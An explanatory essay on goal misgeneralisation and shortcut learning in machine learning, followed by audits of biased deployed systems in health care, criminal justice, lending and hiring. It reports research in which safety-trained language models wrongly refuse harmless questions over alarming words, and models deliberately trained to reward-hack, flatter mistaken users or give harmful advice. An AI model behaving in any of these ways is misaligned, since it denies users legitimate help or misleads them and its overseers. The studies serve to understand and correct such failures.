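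### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The 56 exceptions were some evidence against relying on the background, but sometimes the data contain none. Suppose everyone in the firm's records who attended the college also passed the skills test, and everyone else failed it. The college rule, the test rule and any weighted mix of the two would then make the same decision about every past applicant, including those in the hold-out set.

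This is *underspecification*, in which many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a general problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which of these models training produces depends on the method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as a network's random starting values. Two firms could therefore train the same software on the same records, get identical test scores, and reject different people once the recruiting visits stop.

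### Why training prefers the easier cue

In the original college case, the model learned to rely on the college because it predicted performance more accurately than the test did (90% against 80%). Waterbirds is more puzzling because the bird determines the label in every image, whatever the background, so a network that recognised the birds could be right every time.

The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to pick up simple patterns before complicated ones. Blue water is presumably easier to detect than the shape of a bird's bill. Once a network has learned the easy pattern, the training signal for learning other patterns also weakens, an effect researchers call *gradient starvation*.

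When a model outputs a probability *p* and trains on the standard logistic loss, each image changes the weight on a feature *x* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*x*, where *y* is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. At the start *p* is about 0.5, so for a waterbird the factor (*y* − *p*) is about 0.5. If the background alone later raises *p* to 0.98, the factor falls to 0.02, and the image changes the weights on the bird's own features only 1/25 as much as before. Images with a misleading background still produce large changes, but there are few of them, and a large network can fit them by memorising.

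This mechanism matters less for a simple scorecard that adds up a few weights, because the standard way of fitting one leads to the same best weights regardless of the order in which it learns them. A scorecard can still rely on a bad cue, but usually because that cue predicted best in the records, as the college did.

The Waterbirds results are seven years old and came from a network that is small by current standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the image models of 2026. But researchers have since found shortcuts in much larger language models. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models had partly learned to react to the standard formatting around a request and to alarming words such as "exploit". They refused harmless questions that contained those words, and removing the formatting without changing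 the request made them less safe.

Liu and colleagues tracked the use of these shortcuts during training. The models' dependence on the formatting grew in the first 40 steps. Over the next 60 it shrank, but wrongful refusals kept rising, which suggests that the models had started relying on the alarming words instead. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal was very weak. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, though Liu and colleagues offer only a heuristic analysis of the cause.

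### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in some environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a simple video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall.

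Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, since it was always for getting the coin, but in every training level going right also led to the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They think the difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues similarly found that the agent in their version earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

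Either of two wrong rules, "go right" or "head for the wall", could explain this behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So two parts of the agent had learned different wrong rules, and someone who looked only at the critic would have mispredicted what the agent did.

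Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

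### A definition that doesn't require a mind

Shah, Varma and colleagues call such failures *goal misgeneralisation* and define it using two other terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning gets it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model trained successfully on one task meets a new setting in which:

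- it is still capable of the intended task,
- its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so the objection that a screener has no goals doesn't apply.

One of their examples shows why the second and third conditions matter. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it shared the world with a bot that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the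 top of the map, a failure of capability that did much less damage.

Another example is much closer to a hiring model because it contains no neural network. Alice wants software to book her flights, and it learns her preferences by finding weights that explain her past choices. Her true weights are −5 for each stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of cost. But the flight she chose was always the only one without a stop, so her dislike of stops explains every choice, and the data barely constrain the other two weights. The software happens to settle on −5 for stops, +2 for night flights and +1 for cost, which also matches every past choice. It is then offered two direct flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. Alice would prefer the day flight, since her true weights give the two flights scores of −3 and −12, but the software scores them 3 and 11 and books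 the night flight.

### Classifiers and agents compared

The same sequence of events occurs in Waterbirds, CoinRun and the college case.

| | Waterbirds network | CoinRun agent | College model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Naming the type of bird | Getting the coin | Predicting good performance |
| The cue that matched it | Background | Right-hand end of the level | College attended |
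| How often they matched in training | In most images | In every level | For 90% of applicants |
| What broke the match | Scoring rare combinations separately | Moving the coin | The end of the recruiting visits |
| The skill that survived | Recognising backgrounds | Getting past obstacles and enemies | Reading a résumé's education section |

The two rules matched perfectly only in CoinRun, where no training example contradicted the wrong rule. The other two datasets contained exceptions, but too few to change the outcome of ordinary training.

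A greater difference is that the CoinRun agent keeps acting on its wrong goal. It makes hundreds of moves, and its surviving ability to avoid danger takes it all the way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable one only causes accidents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists goal misgeneralisation as a way people could lose control of advanced AI even after specifying its goals perfectly. A classifier gives only one answer. A wrong answer may lead a firm to reject someone, but the classifier won't do anything further to keep that person out.

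Shah, Varma and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classifiers "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The system was meant to detect tumours but had learned the misgeneralised goal of detecting rulers.

The version of the college model that also uses the skills test meets their definition. Lowering its bar for acceptance after the visits end raises its accuracy from 50% to 77%, so it is capable of the intended task. Without that adjustment, its behaviour is perfectly consistent with picking the college's graduates rather than able people. A model that used only the college would make exactly the same decisions, but it would fail the first condition because no small adjustment could make it recognise ability. Its failure would therefore count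 as one of capability.

The same question arises for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues showed that this kind of network can learn to classify waterbirds on land correctly with different training, but this doesn't show that the ordinarily trained network had the ability and failed to use it. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune that network briefly on a few more such images and measure how fast it improved.

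The third condition also rules out less for a classifier than for an agent. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level is difficult, so an agent that reliably does so has clearly learned to do something. But almost any systematic error by a classifier can be redescribed as success at another task, such as detecting rulers. Shah, Varma and colleagues ask that the other task be "non-trivial", but it is debatable whether only checking for the name of a college meets that standard.

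Langosco and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent's path through its environment must look more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a fixed, unoptimised policy. In a simple grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program walking straight to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that wandered until it found a memorised route. The test can't be applied to a classifier, which has no path to examine. They also say that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in *supervised learning*, or learning from labelled examples, which all the hiring models use.

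So a biased classifier can be an example of goal misgeneralisation under the broader definition, but it shows only a weak form of that problem's most worrying feature, which is skill that persists but serves the wrong goal.

### A shortcut among four kinds of misalignment

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) treats a shortcut as a form of misalignment. Consistency training teaches a language model to give similar answers to related inputs, usually without anyone supplying the right answers. Developers like it because it is cheap, but the model's similar answers can all be wrong.

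Africa and Mani trained open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. Some learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (*reward hacking*), some to agree with users who are mistaken (*sycophancy*), and some to give harmful advice on one subject, which they then gave on other subjects too (*emergent misalignment*). The rest learned a spurious correlation. They were trained to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and in the training set every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. The ratings were accurate, but a mention of ambiance was enough to predict them.

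The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training and retested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected if the training had no systematic effect. The training did affect the other failures: reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, while sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually got worse.

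Two of the seven methods come closer to a targeted remedy because they train a model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it would without the cue. The method that matches the model's answers reduced reliance on the shortcut by 13.2 percentage points on average, while the one that matches its internal activity increased reliance by 9.5 points. With only 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant.

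It isn't clear why the shortcut changed so little. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, and weakens brittle misbehaviour, such as reward hacking. A shortcut seems stable, since a review that mentions ambiance does so however someone phrases the question. Their account might therefore have predicted that the shortcut would get stronger. Perhaps the models already followed it so uniformly that more consistency made little difference.

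The study therefore gives little support to grouping the shortcut with the other three behaviors. The researchers chose to call all four misalignment, but a treatment that affected the other three left the shortcut roughly unchanged. Those three didn't behave alike either, so the results give equally little support to the view that misalignment is one condition with one cure.

### Do the remedies carry over?

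There is reason to doubt that a remedy for shortcuts in classifiers would also work in agents, as it should if the problem is the same in both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that methods which normally improve performance in new settings may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. Suppose an agent plans using one component that predicts what will happen and another that judges how good that outcome would be. If the judgement is biased, better predictions only help the agent plan for the wrong outcome.

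Sagawa and colleagues developed **group-robust training** for classifiers. It minimises the loss on the group *g* with the highest average loss, max_g E_g[ℓ], rather than the average loss over all examples. For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background.

Training the network to minimise loss in its worst-performing group did little at first, because a network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss left in any group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% for birds and stayed at 41.1% for hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training before the network could memorise everything, and worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% for birds and 88.3% for hair colour, while average accuracy fell by up to about 3 points. Under ordinary training, stopping early reduced worst-group accuracy for birds from 60.0% to 6.7%, since a network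 that can't memorise the exceptions gets its best average accuracy from a shortcut that misclassifies them.

Group-robust training would work in the college case. There are four groups: good and poor performers from the college, and good and poor performers from elsewhere. The college rule is right about everyone in two groups and wrong about all 50 people in each of the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The skills test is right about 80% of every group. Group-robust training would therefore produce a model that relies on the test, and its accuracy would be 10 points lower than the college rule's on the old records but 30 points higher once the visits end.

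Reweighting requires someone to suspect in advance that the college is a shortcut, and it needs exceptions to learn from. The method isn't limited to classifiers, so one could group CoinRun levels by the position of the coin. But if every coin is at the end, there is only one group, and reweighting can't help. The designers then have to make new levels, as Langosco and colleagues did, but an employer can't produce new examples as easily.

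Group-robust training also corrects only shortcuts. The ratings model predicts every rating correctly, so it has no loss in any group and the method doesn't change it. In the commute case, the only cue is the length of the commute. Within each commuting group, any rule that raises accuracy on stayers lowers accuracy on leavers by the same amount. If all mistakes count equally, the best possible worst-group accuracy is 50%, which the firm could achieve by tossing a coin for each applicant. This would give the 180 distant applicants who would have stayed a better chance, but the firm would have to ignore commute length, the only information it has.

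Armstrong and colleagues tested a remedy that has an agent consider several possible rules. They let the agent see levels with the coin in new places, without rewarding it there. Their software produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, reaching the end or getting the coin, and a person picked the right one. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both guesses, without the human choice, got it in 65.42%. The software is proprietary and most of its developers' evidence comes from this one game, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

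The idea came from work on classifiers, and it suits the college case. The firm could train one model on the college and another on the skills test, and track how often they disagree. They disagree on 260 of 1,000 applicants in the old records, and on 500 of 1,000 after the visits end. The firm would see this jump as soon as the new applications arrived, long before it learned how anyone performed. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest referring such disagreements to people but warn that this can make a system too cautious. In this case, people would have to review half of all applicants.

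**Looking inside the model** is the most direct approach. Marks and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, identified internal features that a classifier of people's occupations relied on, and removed those that carried a gender cue. Such a method doesn't need a set of exceptions, but someone must be able to recognise that a feature is irrelevant. This is easy for gender and occupation but harder for the college, which looks relevant to anyone who hasn't heard about the recruiters. (Whether such edits work on language models that screen applicants is a separate question.)

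Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the CoinRun screen most affected the critic's estimates. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but they couldn't tell from the maps alone whether the coin mattered too. Moving the coin and opening the wall gave much clearer answers. For an agent with several interacting parts, experiments on behaviour may still be the better guide. Removing a bad feature from one part of such an agent could also leave another part's wrong rule intact.

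### From the laboratory to the loan office

These experiments show that a model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels, but they provide very little evidence about how often models in use have done so. Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, and call for research on how likely such failures are in practice. Africa and Mani likewise induced every failure they studied.

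Some shortcuts have appeared without anyone planting them, such as the rulers in the skin photographs. Shah, Varma and colleagues also cite a pneumonia detector that was more likely to diagnose the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. So shortcuts also arise outside contrived tests. But these examples come from medical images, and they don't show how often a model trained on loan records does something similar, especially if that model is a simple scorecard.

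Laboratory tests also tend to break the link between the cue and the outcome completely. Every review in Africa and Mani's test set contradicted the pattern that the models had learned. In practice the link may only weaken. If the firm had cut back its visits instead of ending them, so that 60% of good candidates and 40% of poor ones came from the college, the college rule would be right 60% of the time. It would still be a bad rule, but the decline would be harder to notice.

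Researchers can measure worst-group accuracy because they know what kind of bird is in every picture. An employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires, so the firm would know that half its hires had turned out badly, but not that it had rejected 450 good applicants.

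## What audits of deployed systems found

The descriptions of the college, ratings and commute models included the causes of their decisions. An auditor of a real system has to infer the cause from the decisions, usually without seeing the training data, the label or the loss. Audits have therefore been much better at finding disparities than at explaining them.

### A health-care score that predicted costs

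American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the model's inputs, its label, its predictions and each patient's later health, data that auditors almost never get.

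The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The model was trained to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for this gap, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. The model didn't use race as an input, and an audit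 that only compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found no problem.

This is label choice bias, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested that diagnosis by changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's records, then looked at the 3% of patients who scored highest on each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
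|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The new label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, to 26.7%. A larger and better-known rise from the same research, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The simulation used patients' actual health, which would not be available to a model in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

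Human oversight did much less to correct the bias. When patients scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling them and showed the doctors details from their records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score level. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

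The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction follows from how bias was measured, because the measure counts chronic conditions and the new label gives weight to health. The figure also doesn't measure any change in patients' health.

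The manufacturer's reaction suggests that the original model did not do what its operators wanted. However, one aim of these programmes is to save money, and cost is a reasonable thing to predict for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and increase some other kinds of spending. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. Using that label would have identified more of the avoidable costs (21.5% against 18.7%) and selected more Black patients. So the original label probably served the hospital badly even if saving money was its only aim.

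### COMPAS and its critics

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in several American states have used it in bail and sentencing decisions. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

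Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag 28.0% of the Black defendants and 47.7% of the white ones. Its mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, because a judge who sees a score needs to know how likely someone with that score is to reoffend. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white defendants it flagged. A flag therefore indicated roughly the same risk for both groups, and if anything understated the risk for Black defendants.

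*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. The error affects the 63% and 59% figures, but it barely changes the gap in false alarms that made the story famous.

### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that their measures have to disagree when groups reoffend at different rates. Her result uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

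- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model doesn't flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken flags, *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

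FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 47%, and a base rate of 0.3 gives 20%.

Suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 1,000, and 300 people in each group reoffend. In each group the model flags 350 people, of whom 210 reoffend and 140 don't. It therefore makes the same number of each kind of mistake in both groups, with 140 people wrongly flagged and 90 reoffenders missed. But the 140 wrongly flagged people are out of 300 who don't reoffend in group A, and out of 700 in group B.

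A court could equalise the false-positive rates by ignoring 200 of group A's 350 flags, chosen at random. About 90 reoffenders and 60 others would still be flagged, so group A's false-positive rate would fall to 20% and its PPV would stay at 60%. But 70% of group A's reoffenders would now go unflagged, compared with 30% of group B's. The two groups can have the same PPV, false-positive rate and false-negative rate only if their base rates match or the predictions are perfect.

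A designer may sincerely want a flag to indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and also want people who won't reoffend to face the same risk of being flagged in either group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model can meet both goals and also catch reoffenders equally well in each group. The model then falls short because the designer's goals conflict, and optimising for them more faithfully won't help until someone decides which one to give up. This is a problem for the idea that a biased model merely departs from one correct specification.

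Better prediction reduces the conflict. If the PPV rises to 0.9, the two false-positive rates fall to 7.8% and 3.3%, and the gap between them shrinks from 27 points to under 5. Some specifications are also still better than others despite the result. A model that flagged people at random within each group, or ignored relevant evidence, would be worse than COMPAS by almost any standard.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the dispute has drawn attention away from other questions. He regards fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, not as constraints a model must satisfy. He also asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no disparity, since jailing people before trial for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race.

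He cites research by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In terms of the firm's hiring rule, courts have underestimated the loss from detention, so the threshold for detaining is too low for everybody. This loss is an externality because the defendant bears it, and equalising error rates between races would leave it in place.

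### Arrests and crimes

ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests, which Coston and colleagues warn can be a poor stand-in for crime. This could affect the base rates. Suppose half of each group commits a new crime, but police arrest every offender in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.3, the same as in the example above. The whole conflict between the two measures would come from the difference in arrest rates, and some of the people counted as false alarms in group B would have offended without getting caught.

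The Broward County records can't show how much of the real gap arose this way. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, since it depends on which crimes people commit and where police patrol. COMPAS may have label choice bias, but ProPublica's data can't prove it. The data also can't show whether it relies on shortcuts, because the COMPAS formula is secret.

A risk score's effect on people depends partly on how judges use it, so it can't be determined from the formula alone. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Narayanan cites research that attributes this difference to what judges did after the model had produced its scores. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

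### Lending: prices, thin files and colleges

Mortgage lenders set interest rates partly by algorithm, and higher rates for minority borrowers may or may not reflect a higher risk of default. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates discrimination from risk by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies. They charge a fee for the guarantee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender doesn't bear the risk of default on these loans, so two borrowers with the same fee should cost it about the same.

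Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than comparable white borrowers. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these loans and a second set with federal insurance. Removing the loan officer did not reliably remove the difference, since online lenders that relied heavily on algorithms had similar disparities on the guaranteed loans and smaller ones on some of the insured loans.

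But interest is only part of the price, since borrowers can pay more up front for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied federally insured loans and found that differences in these payments offset the racial gaps in interest rates. This weakens the claim that pricing is unfair in that part of the market.

If a gap remains elsewhere, a plausible explanation is that some borrowers compare fewer offers, and a lender that maximises profit charges them more. Like the commute model, such a model would predict correctly and benefit the lender at its customers' expense. But the diagnosis is undetermined, because we can't tell from interest rates alone what the lenders' algorithms were optimising.

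Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because these borrowers' credit files contain less information. Letting the model use race would do little to fix this.

Missing information can keep people from getting loans. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. In each of two groups, half the applicants have a 96% chance and half have an 80% chance. The first group has long credit histories, so the lender can tell the two kinds of applicant apart and approves the half with a 96% chance. The second group has almost no credit history, so the lender's best estimate for each applicant is 88%, and it rejects them all.

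The 88% estimate is correct on average. The label is right, the lender relies on no misleading cue, and adding more borrowers with equally empty files to the training data would not help, so this disparity fits none of the three types of failure. The lender loses too, because it turns away good customers. The effect can also go the other way. If the lender's bar were 85%, everyone in the second group would get a loan, including the riskier half.

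Blattner and Nelson used an economic model of the American mortgage market to estimate the size of the problem. They concluded that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a large part of what looks like prejudice in a credit model could be ignorance. (The ignorance may still have an unjust history, since people whom lenders turned away in the past have shorter files now.)

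In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest had trained models on discretionary human decisions and had failed to test them for unfair effects. Earnest agreed to new controls and testing without admitting it had broken the law.

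The default-rate allegation resembles the college case but could describe either of two failures. If graduates of certain colleges default more often than other applicants with the same incomes and debts, the cue is accurate, but the model penalizes reliable graduates for their classmates' defaults. If the college doesn't help predict default once the lender knows an applicant's finances, relying on it is closer to a shortcut. Training on discretionary decisions would be label choice bias. The parties can settle without establishing which of these happened or how much each contributed.

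### Amazon's abandoned screener

The best-known biased hiring model, Amazon's, is also one of the worst documented. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from an October 2018 Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin, who relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

According to Dastin, an Amazon team began building a résumé screener in 2014 that rated candidates from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the screener marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but couldn't rule out that other terms would have the same effect. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

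Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations, though they didn't rely on them alone. Nobody outside the company has examined the model, and no one has published its error rates or the size of the penalty for women.

The most important missing detail for the diagnosis is what the models were trained to predict. If they learned to predict whom Amazon had hired, and recruiters had favoured men, the fault was label choice bias. If they learned to find résumés that resembled those of past applicants, the word "women's" counted against people because it was rare, which would make it a spurious cue. Dastin also reported that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so the tool may have failed in several ways at once. Writers who present it as a textbook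 case of a spurious correlation are claiming more than is known.

### A bookshelf in the background

Retorio, a German product, assessed job candidates' personalities from short videos. Narayanan describes how the reporters Harlan and Schnuck (2021) digitally altered a video and submitted it again. The candidate scored much higher with a bookshelf in the background, or with glasses.

The reporters changed only the background and kept the person, the words and the voice the same, so they could be sure that the background affected the score. Adding a bookshelf to a video doesn't change anyone's personality, so Retorio is the clearest example of a shortcut among these systems. It is still unclear where the shortcut came from. If the model learned from other people's impressions of the candidates, and those people were impressed by books, it was predicting its label correctly and the error was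 in the label.

Narayanan thinks vendors have benefited from the public's focus on discrimination. They commission bias audits and advertise the results, though a model that scored all applicants by the furniture behind them might easily pass such an audit. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use for job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system and getting none. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' theory that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces which applicants are desirable, and so may reproduce old biases. The plaintiffs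 also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have indicated his race. Workday disputes the claim about its training data and says its tools assess only qualifications.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim against Workday but let the disparate impact claim proceed. She accepted that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers, according to Financial Express's *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. She rejected Workday's argument that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In June 2026 she let the plaintiffs pursue a claim about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment,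 which can result from illness or disability, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants and presented statistics on rejection rates. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs claim that these rates differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

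Numbers like these rule out chance, but they are a poor guide to the size of the disparity. If half of all applicants are rejected, 18 standard deviations corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 percentage points when two groups have a million applicants each, and about 13 points when they have 10,000 each. The figures also don't show whether the software or the employers caused the gap.

Mobley's own experience is weak evidence too. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. If the chance were 3%, about one in 21 would get none. Rejections in the middle of the night suggest that a computer sent them, but it could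 have been applying a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments in the opposition Workday filed on 10 November 2026. The plaintiffs are challenging three features. One compares an applicant's skills with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer sets them up for itself. It says that most of the 15,000 or more people in the age claim have no evidence that any of the features assessed them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

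Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail everywhere. A harmful feature could lower an applicant's chances from 8% to 4%, and the applicant would still get mostly rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. A better test would be whether the gap between groups widened at the same employers after they switched a feature on.

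As of December 2026, the judge has not ruled on the larger classes or on Workday's request to break up the age claim. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The diagnosis will remain undetermined until someone establishes what the tools learned from and how employers used them.

### Welfare fraud in two Dutch cities

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated those with high scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' notes. It was trained on the results of 12,707 earlier investigations.

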